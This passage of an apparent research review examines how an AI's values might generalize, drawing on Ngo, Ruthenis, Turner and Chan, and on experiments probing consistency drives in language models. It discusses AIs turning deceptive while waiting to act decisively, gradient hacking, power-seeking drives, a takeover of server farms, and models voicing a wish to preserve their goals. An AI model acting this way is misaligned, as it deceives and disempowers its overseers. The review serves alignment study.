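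In one of his harmful examples, an AI values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy, and systematizes these into gaining influence over humans. Suppose a lonely man talks to it every evening. While the AI values the connection itself, it might be glad to hear that he has joined a choir, but once it values influence, the choir competes with it for influence over him.

In a more benign example, an AI that values human morality and coordinating with other AIs systematizes these values into benevolence towards other agents. It might then deal fairly with a kind of agent that its training didn't cover. But the new value no longer gives people a special place, so much still depends on how the AI weighs their interests against those of other agents.

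Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict which kind of systematization an AI will undergo, or to detect it afterwards. The AI might stop valuing aligned behaviour for its own sake and start treating it as a means to other goals, without much change in how it represents that behaviour internally. It might become deceptive just by deciding to carry on as before until it could act more decisively. Ngo also suggests that an AI might not systematize its values until it meets a new situation, much as a politician who sincerely promises to govern well may not think seriously about what she wants to do with power until she has won it.

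Chan argued that sufficiently varied training favours agents that pursue reward itself. Ngo agrees that an AI could systematize obedience and appearing trustworthy into getting high reward, but he doubts that this value would last. Reward is well defined only during training, so further systematization should push the AI towards values that apply more widely. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has suggested that an AI might care about reward only in episodes that become part of its training data. Ngo thinks this concept is too messy to be stable. For example, developers might be training several versions of the model, or might decide whether to use an episode based on what the AI does in it.

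### When training does it, and when the agent does

Ngo tried to connect simplicity and conservatism to how developers train neural networks. The usual method, gradient descent, improves a network through many small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. One source of conservatism is that the network's values therefore change slowly by default. Earlier layers can also be harder to change than later ones, because the training signal may fade as it travels back through the network, so core values stored in early layers may be better protected. Developers may also add conservatism deliberately, because a model whose core parts kept shifting would be unreliable.

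Training also creates pressures towards simplicity. Gradient descent has a well-known bias towards simple solutions, and developers often strengthen it with techniques such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Ngo also imagined developers rewarding an AI for accurately describing its intentions before each task, which might lead it to favour intentions it can explain and justify quickly.

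How much the weights change is probably a poor measure of conservatism. Ngo notes that an AI could keep most of its goals while changing which are terminal and which are instrumental, as the honest woman did. He would rather measure both conservatism and simplicity by looking at which circuits cause an output, but researchers would first need better tools.

In the process described so far, training systematizes the AI's values without the AI deliberately taking part. But Ngo thinks it is sometimes better to regard the AI as an active participant. It might think through how to trade off its goals in an unfamiliar situation, and training might then build the result into its weights. Or it might work out which new values would best systematize its current ones, and intend for training to make them permanent. Ngo counts the second case as gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences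 its own training.

This difference matters for the continuity claim because existing shards can only steer a change that the agent thinks about. If gradient descent gradually merges two values while the AI is practising chess, no shard can oppose the merger, but if the AI reasons its way to the same result, any active shard that looks far enough ahead can. A defender of shard theory should therefore worry more about systematization through training than through philosophical reasoning, even though the latter is easier to imagine.

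One commenter on the post thought Ngo's account described training well but not self-reflection, because an AI that suddenly became able to modify itself might follow idiosyncratic considerations without the guardrails that people have. Ngo replied that the account seemed a good description of how people's values change when they reflect, and asked why AIs should be different. Ruthenis had nearly the opposite complaint, that people mostly systematize their values by doing moral philosophy, so gradient descent's bias towards simplicity can't explain why they do it. Ruthenis also doubted that an agent would have a strong enough reason to systematize its values at all.

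### Values that become narrower

An agent can also simplify its values by making them more specific, which Ngo calls value concretization. His example is an AI that has learned to value acquiring resources and then trains further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money earns as much reward there as valuing resources in general. If valuing money is also simpler, the broader value may fade. People do something like this when they start out wanting to do good in general and, after some years, care mainly about one cause.

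Concretization can displace trained values that systematization leaves in place. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI has five values, each with a complexity of 10 units, and that one principle with a complexity of 15 units absorbs four of them. The fifth value's share of the total complexity rises from one-fifth to two-fifths (10 units out of 25), so dropping it would now simplify the AI's values proportionally more. A value that isn't absorbed may therefore be more likely to be dropped than it was before.

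Ngo also sees a hopeful side to concretization. An AI that behaves well only to further some hidden goal may earn the same reward as one that simply wants to behave well. If the hidden goal rarely affects what the AI does, it is extra complexity that training might remove. Systematization and concretization could then push a model's values in opposite directions for a long time.

### Would the values become absurdly simple?

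Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned of AIs that would fill the universe with tiny molecular squiggles of no value to anyone. Such an AI would have taken systematization to an extreme. Ngo gave two reasons to doubt that this would happen.

His first reason is conservatism. An AI would start with goals related to its training tasks, so wanting squiggles would seem alien to it. If it were anywhere near as conservative as people are, it would hesitate to let its values change so much. Ngo expects early advanced AIs to be even more conservative than people, because human brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need simplicity more.

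The second is that simplicity depends on the agent's world model. "Doing what God wants" is a strange value for someone who doesn't believe in any gods, because she would need extra concepts to represent it. A superintelligent AI would still have concepts at many scales, from molecules to societies. Ngo therefore thinks that maximising power or intelligence could be fairly simple for it to represent, and much closer to its original values than squiggles are. Maximising human flourishing might be only slightly less simple.

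These are better reasons to doubt squiggles than to expect a good outcome, since an AI that maximised power would be no safer. Conservatism is also a weaker safeguard against gradual change.

Ngo also noted that simplifying an agent's values might not make the whole agent simpler, because a simple value can require complicated plans. A utilitarian, for example, must work out the effects of everything she does, though she can save effort by relying on rules of thumb most of the time. Many separate rules can also be hard to apply, as when religious scholars argue endlessly about what each one means for modern life. Ngo concluded that the subject needed a more sophisticated notion of simplicity.

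He had already argued that increasingly intelligent AIs would systematize their goals until they became squiggle maximisers. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he argued that their existing goals might resist by bargaining with the wish to systematize. On this account, AIs become squiggle maximisers only in the limiting case where that wish has an arbitrarily strong bargaining position.

Ngo also clarified what he meant by conservatism. Scott Garrabrant had convinced him that he was combining the idea that an agent owes something to the interests of agents that already exist with the idea that large agents grow by merging smaller ones. Ngo said he mainly meant the first, which makes conservatism sound more like loyalty to one's earlier selves than reluctance to change.

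### Ruthenis's value compilation

A year before Ngo's post, Ruthenis's *Value Formation* described a similar process, value compilation, in which the planner works out what an agent's heuristics are for.

Suppose someone becomes tense whenever she hears crunching sounds in a forest at night. On reflection, she realises that this reaction protects her from ambush, and she adopts avoiding ambush as a goal. She can now do things that the reaction would never have prompted, such as camping away from a noisy waterfall so that she can hear her surroundings. She then takes this goal, together with her tendency to flee from fights she can't win, as evidence of a broader goal of staying alive. She can repeat the process until few separate goals remain.

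Ruthenis describes the combining step more exactly with an example. One heuristic keeps a quantity A near a certain level, another does the same for B, and together they keep a third quantity, C, within a narrow range. The planner guesses that both heuristics exist to control C, and adopts that as a goal with roughly their combined strength. It then stops caring about A and B, and abandons their old levels if those no longer keep C within its range.

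For example, a man grows up rich and loves expensive cars and silk pillows. As an adult, he concludes that he values high status. He still likes the cars and pillows, but only as signs of status, and he would happily exchange them for yachts and champagne, a trade he would have thought terrible as a child.

Sometimes the planner finds no common purpose behind two values, such as a person's taste in fruit and her opinions about commas, and keeps both. If two values directly conflict, it may suppress the weaker one, or break that value into parts and try again to reconcile the two. For example, a smoker who cares about his health might realise that he smokes to relax and to look cool, and buy a stylish fidget toy instead.

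The order of these steps can affect the result. Ruthenis imagines someone who likes looking at spiders and reading about them but panics when one is near, with all three reactions equally strong. If she lives where spiders are rare, she will conclude that she likes spiders. When she moves somewhere full of them, she may decide that she likes them only from a distance, or suppress the fear altogether. If she had grown up there, she might have decided that spiders are fairly interesting but frightening.

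Ruthenis thought such accidents might matter less for an AI whose weights no longer change. In a person, a compiled value develops its own shard and takes over the reinforcement that would have maintained the older ones, which may then die out. In an AI with fixed weights, the original heuristics would stay as they were, and the compiled value would exist only in the AI's thoughts. If the AI noticed a mistake, it could return to the heuristics and compile them again. But being able to fix mistakes would not bring the correct result any closer to what the AI's developers wanted.

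This is a serious problem for alignment because an AI with a strong shard for valuing people might decide that it values humanity only as an instance of something more abstract, such as all possible sapient life. It could then give people up as readily as the man gave up his cars.

Turner praised the post but disagreed with much of it. He doubted that the planner would be in charge, and he thought Ruthenis relied too heavily on what training would select for. Ruthenis had argued that a person who knows only one society's norms would be lost in an alien civilisation, while a utilitarian could still make moral judgments there. Turner replied that most human caring doesn't consist of internalised norms. He expected large, frequently active shards, such as those for going home or making people happy, to carry over to new surroundings well enough.

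He also asked what compilation would mean for an agent with one shard for diamonds and another for eating ice cream. Ruthenis answered that the two wouldn't merge, and that the agent would pursue a weighted combination of both. This narrows the threat from compilation to values for which the planner can find a plausible deeper purpose. Concern for people, unlike a taste for ice cream, invites that kind of explanation.

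Ruthenis allowed that some heuristics can interfere with compilation. A person might refuse to follow any line of thought that ends in hating her friends, or stop compiling at some point and accept that her decisions will be less consistent. Ruthenis thought this is how people come to keep strict moral rules, and suggested that developers might try to stop an AI's compilation at a similar point. By October 2023, Ruthenis preferred a simpler explanation, in which agents translate their values between levels of abstraction.

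### Coalitions that leave a shard out

Ngo regards his account as broadly consistent with shard theory, but he thinks discussions of shards overlook how much systematization could change an agent's motivations. In shard terms, negotiation could itself produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power, as happens to honesty in his example. In *ricraz's shortform* (2024), a page of his short posts, he added that ordinary moral shards, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into a thoroughly utilitarian subagent.

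Even an agent's strongest shard could lose out this way, as kindness did in the man whose loyalty and enjoyment of mocking together outweighed it. Because systematization can undermine values, Ngo is sceptical when people cite shards as evidence that AI is very unlikely to be dangerous, though he still considers research on shards valuable. In *Coalitional agency*, he is somewhat more hopeful about what a capable agent might preserve. He finds it easy to fulfil the wishes of his past selves because he is now smarter and has more resources, and he hopes AIs will treat humans in the same way. This is easiest to imagine for a wish that takes only a little time or money. Honesty is a harder case, because an agent gives up the most by being honest when a lie would be most useful.

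## Why would a wish for consistency override other values?

Ruthenis's main objection to Ngo was that nothing seems to make an agent replace its values with a simpler one. In a comment on *Value systematization*, Ruthenis imagined an agent with three terminal values, X, Y and Z, that discovers a simpler value, W, from which all three would follow. The agent still cares about X, Y and Z, and learning about W gives it no reason to care about W instead.

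Suppose a man cares about his daughter, his students and his elderly neighbour, and notices that all of them depend on him. When he has to decide quickly, he might ask what would help the people who depend on him, because that is easier than thinking about each of them. But he would use this question only as a shortcut, checking from time to time that it still served the people he started with and ignoring it when it didn't.

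Ruthenis concluded that an agent would switch to W only if it also had a drive to systematize. This drive would itself be a value, and it would have to be strong enough to outweigh coalitions of other values, especially if it changed them a lot. It would also need limits, since, as Ruthenis put it, "the simplest values are no values, after all".

However, a moderate wish for consistency could displace several values one at a time, with help from the rest, without having to overcome a whole coalition at once. When Ngo's honest woman becomes a utilitarian, for example, her kindness often favours the same actions as the new principle, so it may support the principle against her honesty.

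### Where the drive might come from

Ruthenis had once argued that training might produce such a drive, in the form of value compilation. When a general planner starts to form, it needs a goal, but the AI may not have a concept of the training objective, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genetic fitness. No single heuristic is a good substitute, because each serves the objective only in its own context, but together they are a reasonable guide. Training would therefore make compiling these heuristics the planner's overriding goal.

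Ruthenis later found this story convoluted, though still plausible, and replaced it with a simpler explanation that needs no special drive. Suppose a politician cares about two friends, Alice and Bob. She tries to improve the national economy for their sake, but soon thinks only about the economy, because working out how each policy affects them would take too long. Unlike an ideal agent, people forget that a goal like this was a means and end up caring about it for itself.

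Ngo agreed that this probably happens in people. If it were the whole explanation, an AI that kept good records of its reasons might largely avoid systematizing its values. But Ngo thought another pressure mattered more.

### Values that do not settle a case

Ngo answered the objection by arguing that separate values are often underdefined. Someone who believes in both telling the truth and keeping promises may have no procedure for cases where she can't do both. She also may not know whether a misleading silence counts as a lie. She can keep her values as they are, but in many situations she will have no clear answer. Ngo expected highly capable minds to have ways of noticing parts of their thinking that "don't make sense" and correcting them.

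Ruthenis replied that people with strict moral rules hesitate when two rules conflict but still choose, and that an observer could describe them as maximising the sum of two utility functions. Ngo thought this misdescribed them. Many people think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push one person in front of it to save five. They may also think that it makes no moral difference whether someone acts with a lever or with their hands. Assigning weights to the rules leaves the problem of how to choose the weights, because the rules don't determine them and the answer in a rare conflict depends heavily on them.

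Another commenter asked why any of this needed fixing, since an agent could act on whichever value felt stronger at the moment, as people do all the time without thinking.

This reply works well for an agent that faces each choice separately, but less well when choices depend on one another. Suppose a manager knows that her company may close an office. On Monday her honesty is stronger and she tells half the staff, but on Tuesday her wish to spare people worry is stronger and she assures the other half that their jobs are safe. The result is neither honest nor kind, and a settled policy would have served both values better, so both give her a reason to adopt one. But she needs only a rule for such cases, and can still care about honesty and kindness for their own sake.

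### Exceptions instead of principles

The commenter who compared moral judgment to chess expertise thought that an agent could make such rules one special case at a time. If we think of each value as covering a region in the space of possible situations, each special case slightly shifts the border between two regions. After enough special cases, the agent knows much better what its values require.

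The commenter called deliberate reasoning of the kind Ngo describes "explicit systematization". In implicit systematization, a mind adjusts its sense of which value applies without putting a rule into words. Ngo's argument that capable minds correct their own confusion could support either kind, but only the explicit kind seems likely to produce a single principle that overrides the other values.

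The commenter modeled the implicit kind on former chess prodigy Josh Waitzkin's account of how players improve. A beginner learns a fixed value for each piece, and later learns that rooks work better with bishops than with knights, while a queen often works better with a knight. Chess has one overriding aim, but the commenter thought the same kind of learning could work without one, because a mind can learn from the feeling that it acted badly, much as a player learns from a lost game.

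But a chess player gets this feedback from thousands of games, and few people face thousands of serious moral conflicts. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may have no exceptions that fit, while a general principle will still apply. The case for exceptions is therefore weakest in the situations that worry Ngo most, where an AI has new powers and little relevant experience.

Ruthenis described a further way for an agent to simplify its values without finding a principle. Suppose a psychopath loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. His love of money and power always outweighs the urge to kill, so he might save himself the effort of considering that urge by conditioning himself out of it. His behavior would stay the same, provided he was right that the urge could never outweigh the other two values. An agent might discard a reluctance to mislead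 people for the same reason, then face a situation in which that reluctance would have changed its decision.

### Why people simplify their morals

Wei Dai asked why people systematize their values and offered several tentative reasons. We have to put our values into words or symbols to reason about them explicitly, and we simplify them because our capacity for such reasoning is limited. Moral philosophers may compete for status by producing theories that are simple and fit many intuitions. In everyday life, people may want to show that they have the values their community approves of, which is easier if those values are simple to state. Or we may like simple values only because simplicity works so well in our beliefs about the world.

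Dai was unsure how any of this applied to AI. The first reason might apply to a model that reasons in words, although such a model can keep track of far more words than a person can. The last might apply to a model rewarded in training for finding simple explanations in science and mathematics, if the habit carries over to its values.

On most of these explanations, people learn to systematize from the society around them. Some evidence for this comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom one commenter quoted. Haidt read people stories about acts that broke a taboo but harmed nobody, including one about a man who had sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania readily explained their verdicts, but working-class adults whom Haidt recruited outside a McDonald's a few blocks away often seemed baffled that anyone would need a reason.

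The students were also the only one of Haidt's twelve groups in which a majority, 73 per cent, tolerated the man's behaviour. They were as likely as anyone else to say that watching it would bother them, but they often set their disgust aside because nobody was hurt. Their principle seems to have overridden a reaction they still had. This is some evidence that a learned habit of justification can determine which reactions people endorse, although the students may have differed from the other groups in other ways.

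### Can exploitation supply the pressure?

A more general argument for consistency is that others can exploit an inconsistent agent. Suppose a woman has three equally strong shards, for music, friendship and health. When she chooses between two options, she always picks the one most of her shards prefer. Her shards rank three plans for Thursday evening as follows.

| Shard | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
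|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Choir | Dinner | Gym |
| Friendship | Dinner | Gym | Choir |
| Health | Gym | Choir | Dinner |

Two of the three shards prefer choir to dinner, two prefer dinner to the gym, and two prefer the gym to choir. Her preferences are therefore circular, which exposes her to what philosophers call a money pump. If she has a place at choir, she will pay a pound to swap it for the gym, another to swap the gym for dinner, and a third to swap dinner for choir. She is then back where she started with three pounds less, and she would make the same trades again.

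If she added up the strengths of her shards' preferences instead of counting votes, and those strengths stayed the same, her preferences could not form a circle, because each plan would have a fixed total and the totals would rank the plans. But shards respond to context, so the totals may change with the options on offer, and the circle could return.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems people usually cite do not prove that any agent that avoids such losses must have a single utility function. Thornley focused mainly on agents with gaps in their preferences, which for some pairs of options neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. Such an agent can avoid the losses by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

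The same rule helps the woman with the circular preferences. She pays a pound to swap choir for the gym, then refuses to swap the gym for dinner because she has already turned down choir, which she prefers to dinner. She has paid once, for something she preferred to what she had. Defenders of money-pump arguments, such as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, object that a rational agent should choose according to what it can still get. She prefers dinner to the gym, but refuses it only because of an option she no longer has.

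An agent can also avoid exploitation by giving its shards vetoes. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2019 that some agents are best understood as committees that accept a trade only if no member loses by it. Suppose an agent has three hours a week for music and three for friends, and each shard wants as many of its own hours as possible. No series of trades could leave the agent with fewer hours for either, although it has no fixed rate for exchanging one for the other.

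In 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell gave a reason to expect such committees to change. Suppose the agent has three hours of music and three with friends, and a coin toss will decide whether it is offered six hours of music and two with friends, or the reverse. If each shard has a veto, the agent refuses either offer. If the shards agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gets four hours on average. Both gain from fixing a rate of exchange, much as both of Turner's subshards gain from a values handshake.

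The threat of exploitation creates a real pressure towards consistency, and this pressure comes from the agent's existing values rather than a separate drive. But it doesn't answer Ruthenis. An agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of X, Y and Z is already consistent, and nobody can run a money pump on it, so replacing the three values with W would give it no further protection. The threat might explain why an agent would settle how much honesty is worth relative to kindness, but it gives the agent no reason to stop valuing honesty for its own sake.

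### How strong would a learned wish for consistency be?

If a wish for consistency is one shard among many, its strength depends on how often, and in which situations, reward has followed consistent thinking. A philosophy student, for example, wins praise for finding contradictions and loses arguments when others find them in her work. She gets no comparable reward for making her taste in food systematic, which would fit Ngo's observation that people rarely feel any urge to do so.

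On Turner's account, a value's survival depends on its strength during reflection, and a wish for consistency is likely to be strongest then. Disgust, by contrast, is strongest when the disgusting thing is in front of you. A fairly modest wish for consistency could therefore prevail over values that influence everyday behaviour much more.

The wish for consistency should give way when a value that opposes the change is also strongly active during reflection, or when a small exception would remove the conflict. A father who can't justify favouring his own children over others probably won't stop favouring them. He is more likely to doubt the argument against it, or to add that parents have special duties. Because his love for his children is active while he thinks about the question, he is likely to settle on a consistent view that allows for it.

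### Signs of such a drive in language models

The best-known theory of this kind in psychology is Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict, and change some of them to restore consistency. In a standard experiment, researchers ask people to write an essay in favour of a view they reject. Many move towards that view afterwards, and according to the theory they should move further if they believe they chose to write the essay.

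Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted this experiment for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first of two studies, the model wrote 50 essays praising Vladimir Putin, 50 criticising him and 50 on an unrelated topic, the normal distribution. The researchers then told it that the next task was separate and that it should ignore the essay, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales. The ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay. Ratings of his overall leadership were 1.5 points higher after positive essays than after negative ones, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025).

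The second study used 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of them, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would help them more. The table gives average ratings in standard deviations, where higher numbers are more favourable to Putin.

| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
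|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between positive and negative | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Offering GPT-4o a choice made the gap about a third larger. The essays themselves did not seem to explain this, because the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for quality ratings by another model, Claude 3.5. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had "kernels" of a humanlike drive towards consistency, probably through a kind of mimicry, but they did not suggest that it felt discomfort.

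Most of the effect appeared without a choice, however. A language model predicts its next words from all the text before them, so praise for Putin earlier in a conversation may make later praise more likely without any drive for consistency. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study in three versions to test whether it mattered who had written the essay. In some conversations they supplied the essay themselves, and the ratings still moved in its direction. A drive to be consistent with one's own actions can't easily explain this, since the model had not written those essays.

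Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between orders and choices, although they pointed out that small changes in wording often have large and arbitrary effects on a model's output. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only mimicry and that new data refuted their critics' evidence.

The comparison with people is also less secure than it looked. Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a large repetition of the human experiment, in which students wrote in favour of higher tuition fees. Students who were given a choice about writing changed their attitudes no more than those who were not. Other psychologists have suggested that the method might explain why the effect of choice did not appear. If that effect is weak or absent in people,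 GPT-4o may have picked it up from written accounts of how people are supposed to behave.

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its simulated language-model agents followed decision procedures based on dissonance and two rival theories. A minimal agent, included for comparison, showed no attitude change in any experiment. The paper also notes that giving people a chance to affirm a core personal value greatly reduces or eliminates the usual attitude change. This fits the idea that a wish for consistency gives way when more important values are active.

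Better evidence of something like a drive comes from an experiment that varied only whether a model could see its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether a town's latitude was 16.8 or 25.3. They then gave the models advice, presented as coming from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1 per cent when it could.

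Kumaran and colleagues attributed this to "a drive to maintain consistency with prior commitments". But the models also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than an ideal reasoner would, so any such drive was easy to disturb. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes a related tendency to credit options with good features after choosing them, and proposes a method for reducing it. If the method works, developers have some control over the tendency's strength.

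Sticking to an earlier answer is closer to Ngo's conservatism than to systematization, because it preserves what the model has already said. The GPT-4o ratings did change, but they changed to match a recent essay rather than a simpler principle. None of these experiments tested whether a model would give up something it valued to make its values more uniform.

Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged four models on 12 health claims, varying the quality of the evidence and the authority of its source. Some models were much easier to persuade than others, but almost nothing moved any of them on clearly false claims. Pressure that changes a model's position on an uncertain claim may therefore have little effect on a settled one.

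## Do drives for power and knowledge come to dominate?

Consistent thinking helps with many tasks, and money, tools, information and survival help with almost all of them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue the same means even if their final goals were very different, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. Critics of shard theory worry that an agent could also come to want power or knowledge for its own sake, and that this desire could become stronger than the values it once served.

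### How a means becomes an end

A boy washes cars to buy a bicycle, then a guitar, then a tent. Each purchase satisfies a different wish, but he has to earn money for all of them, so each one strengthens his habit of earning. Years later he takes on extra shifts with nothing in mind to buy and enjoys watching his balance grow, though he never decided that money was valuable in itself.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argued that something similar could happen to an AI. They expect that the more consistently a goal goes together with reward, the more likely a system is to learn it. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them even if the developers never rewarded the wrong thing. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* includes such goals among those a future AI might have.

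Ngo calls drives for power and knowledge convergent final goals. His examples are curiosity, gaining access to tools and stockpiling resources, and they are his main guess about which goals an AI would go on to systematize. But he doubts there is a sharp line between means and ends, and compares values to genes. No gene exists for its own sake, but later genes had to be compatible with those that evolved early, so evolution can't easily replace the early ones now. Similarly, a strategy that served an early value can become fixed and give rise to further strategies. On this view, the boy's love of money lasts because many of his other habits now depend on it.

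Turner included this process in his own story, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, in which the AI acquires a power-seeking shard because seeking power helps with many of its training tasks. The AI could work out each time that more power would bring more diamonds, but Turner expected training to write the motive into its weights as well, so that it would seek power without this reasoning. He suggested that this might explain why people can't easily tell, by looking inward, which of their values are means and which are ends.

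Whether an agent wants power as a means or for its own sake affects how it treats others. According to *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, an instrumental goal naturally gives way to other goals that serve the same end. A cook who clears a counter to make a cake will leave room for a colleague's soup, because both dishes help the restaurant. A cook who wanted empty counters for their own sake would have no such reason to share. But the first cook has this reason to be considerate only toward people who serve the same end, and the post notes that a chef devoted to a restaurant might happily harm a taxi driver in another city. An AI that wants power only as a means could still be dangerous to people who play no part in its goals.

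### Goals that come with intelligence

Soares made a similar argument about knowledge in his reply to Turner's diamond story. He thought that an AI rewarded only for approaching diamonds would remain unintelligent, because it would never need to think much. To make it smarter, the trainers would have to put it in situations where it could succeed only by thinking. The rewards would then also promote internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. By the time the AI could reflect, many of its shards would concern thinking rather than diamonds.

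Reward can strengthen both skills and drives, and this argument conflates them. Suppose one student has learned to look things up quickly, and another reads encyclopaedias for pleasure. Only the second has a drive for knowledge, because only her interest affects what she chooses to do. Efficient use of memory seems more like a skill, since a network can store facts compactly without ever preferring a plan because it would save memory.

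A drive to understand the world is more plausible, because an agent often has to choose to find something out. An AI in an unfamiliar maze might do best by first climbing to where it can see the exits. If that works often enough, reward strengthens a tendency to choose plans that lead to better information, which is a shard in the full sense. Turner's AI also has a reason to seek knowledge as a means, because once it can foresee the benefits of understanding itself, its shards push for plans such as reading about its own learning process.

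### Counting the credit

Turner expected the diamond shard to outgrow the others because a diamond is present at every reward. A simple count, with invented numbers, shows how much his expectation depends on the diamond being present every time.

Suppose an agent trains on 100 tasks, ten for each of ten end goals, such as delivering a parcel or repairing a roof. Every task also requires it to gather resources. If each success adds one unit of credit to everything that contributed, each end goal finishes with 10 units and resource-gathering with 100.

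Resource-gathering may receive less credit per task than the end goal because it happens earlier and contributes less directly. But even at one-fifth of a unit per task, it ends up with 20 units, twice as much as any single end goal. It falls behind only if it receives less than one-tenth of a unit per task.

If the trainers instead include the same end goal in every task, as Turner's curriculum does with diamonds, that goal finishes with 100 units.

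| Curriculum | Resource credit per task | Each end goal | Resource-gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten end goals, ten tasks each | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Ten end goals, ten tasks each | 1/5 | 10 | 20 |
| One end goal in all 100 tasks | 1/5 | 100 | 20 |

The count assumes that reward strengthens one general habit of gathering resources. Buying timber for a roof and charging a battery for a delivery might instead involve separate computations. Each of the ten habits would then earn one-fifth of a unit in each of only ten tasks and finish with 2 units, well below the total for its end goal. To develop a general drive for resources, an agent therefore needs a general concept of resources early enough for credit to attach to it.

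The ten end goals may also have something in common. If every task starts with a person's request, then all 100 tasks involve doing what people ask. Ngo and colleagues mention a language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too, which suggests it had learned a fairly general form of obedience. A developer's assistant might therefore have its own equivalent of the diamond. But every task also involves getting a high score, which is why Chan expected varied training to favour agents that pursue reward.

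Every difficult task could also reinforce the drive for understanding that Soares describes. Turner's curriculum gives the drive for diamonds a head start, because the first tasks, such as walking up to a diamond in plain view, require very little understanding. After that, counting the tasks that reinforce each drive can't show which would grow faster.

### Having a drive and obeying it

Turner and his critics agree that a drive for power would probably exist. Whether it would have much influence, and whether it would win when the agent reflects, are separate questions.

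In the example where the agent's resource-gathering shard finished with 20 units and each of its ten end goals with 10, an ordinary task activates one end goal, and the drive for resources is twice as strong. The agent might keep collecting timber for a while after it has enough to mend the roof. In an unfamiliar situation that activates none of the end goals, the drive for resources is unopposed, so the agent could act only to gather more.

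If all ten end goals are active when the agent reflects, however, they outweigh the drive by 100 to 20. The agent could then decide to gather resources only when at least one of those goals requires them. The drive would have strongly influenced the agent's behaviour without winning under reflection. The drive would do much better if long-term planning activated it but left most of the end goals inactive.

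In Turner's story, the power-seeking shard is active in most situations, especially when the AI could gain more options or improve its chances of survival. The diamond shard wins, but the AI's final utility function still includes power, so the AI wants some power beyond what it needs for diamonds. Even a minor value of this kind could matter to people who want to regain some of that power.

### Would the more agentic shards take over?

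Chan's fifth thesis is that "agentic shards", those that pursue a specific goal strategically in every context, will eventually control what the agent does. A woman's concern for her health, for example, might lead her to walk home by a route that avoids the sweet shop. Her craving for sweets then stays inactive and earns no reward, while her concern for her health keeps getting stronger.

Chan illustrated this with a toy model in which each shard has a score, and the agent follows each shard with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If both shards start at 0, each prevails half the time. If the health shard's score rises to 3 while the craving's stays at 0, the health shard prevails about 95 per cent of the time, and at 5 it prevails more than 99 per cent of the time. Training may speed up this shift by removing circuits that the network rarely uses.

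The toy model gives each shard one score for all situations, but shards respond to context. Because the woman avoids the shop, she gets no practice at restraint inside it. If a colleague puts a box of chocolates on her desk, her craving may be as strong as ever, and her concern for her health may never have overridden it there. A strategic shard can therefore control which situations the agent enters and still lose in those the agent fails to avoid.

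The thesis also concerns power over the agent's decisions, which the health shard gains without seeking power over the world. Chan's version adds that the agentic shards in charge will be ones that care about gaining power. This would follow if a shard that sought money and influence for the agent also became better at controlling the agent, but the sweet shop example gives no reason to expect that. A shard that cares about other people could be just as strategic. Chan expected agents to become more coherent over time but was unsure how, and thought the shards might merge and reconcile without any of them seizing power.

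### Resistance and pruning

Turner's main answer to the danger is that the diamond shard would resist the power-seeking shard's growth, as it would any other value drift the AI could foresee. Turner also suggests precautions, including a limit on how strongly each shard can activate, in case deployment activates the power-seeking shard more than training did.

Resisting in this way is harder than resisting an ordinary temptation. When the man in Grietzer's example takes ketamine, his mathematics suffers that evening. But when Turner's AI acquires more computers, it can expect more diamonds, so its diamond shard favours acquiring them. The harm comes only from the accumulated effect of many such decisions on the AI's weights. By the time the AI can foresee that effect, the power-seeking shard may already be strong.

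A drive for power might also fade because it is redundant. Turner imagines a planner flexible enough that the diamond shard can use it to plan a takeover of server farms, even though no such action was rewarded in the past. Such an AI doesn't need a separate drive for power, since it can work out when power would be useful. The drive would rarely change what the AI did, so training that favours simple networks might remove it, as Ngo suggested in his account of value concretization.

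But a habit of gathering whatever looks useful becomes redundant only late in training. Early on, the planner is poor and the AI relies heavily on the habit. Later, the habit may still save the AI computation, and other habits may have come to depend on it. Pruning also stops when training ends, so a drive still present then would remain even if the AI no longer needed it.

### What reinforcement learning does to language models

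If reinforcement learning tends to produce such drives, models should show more of them after it than before. Some early results, based on what models said they wanted, fit this prediction. Ngo and colleagues cite 2022 research in which language models expressed more desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals if they were larger or had undergone more reinforcement learning.

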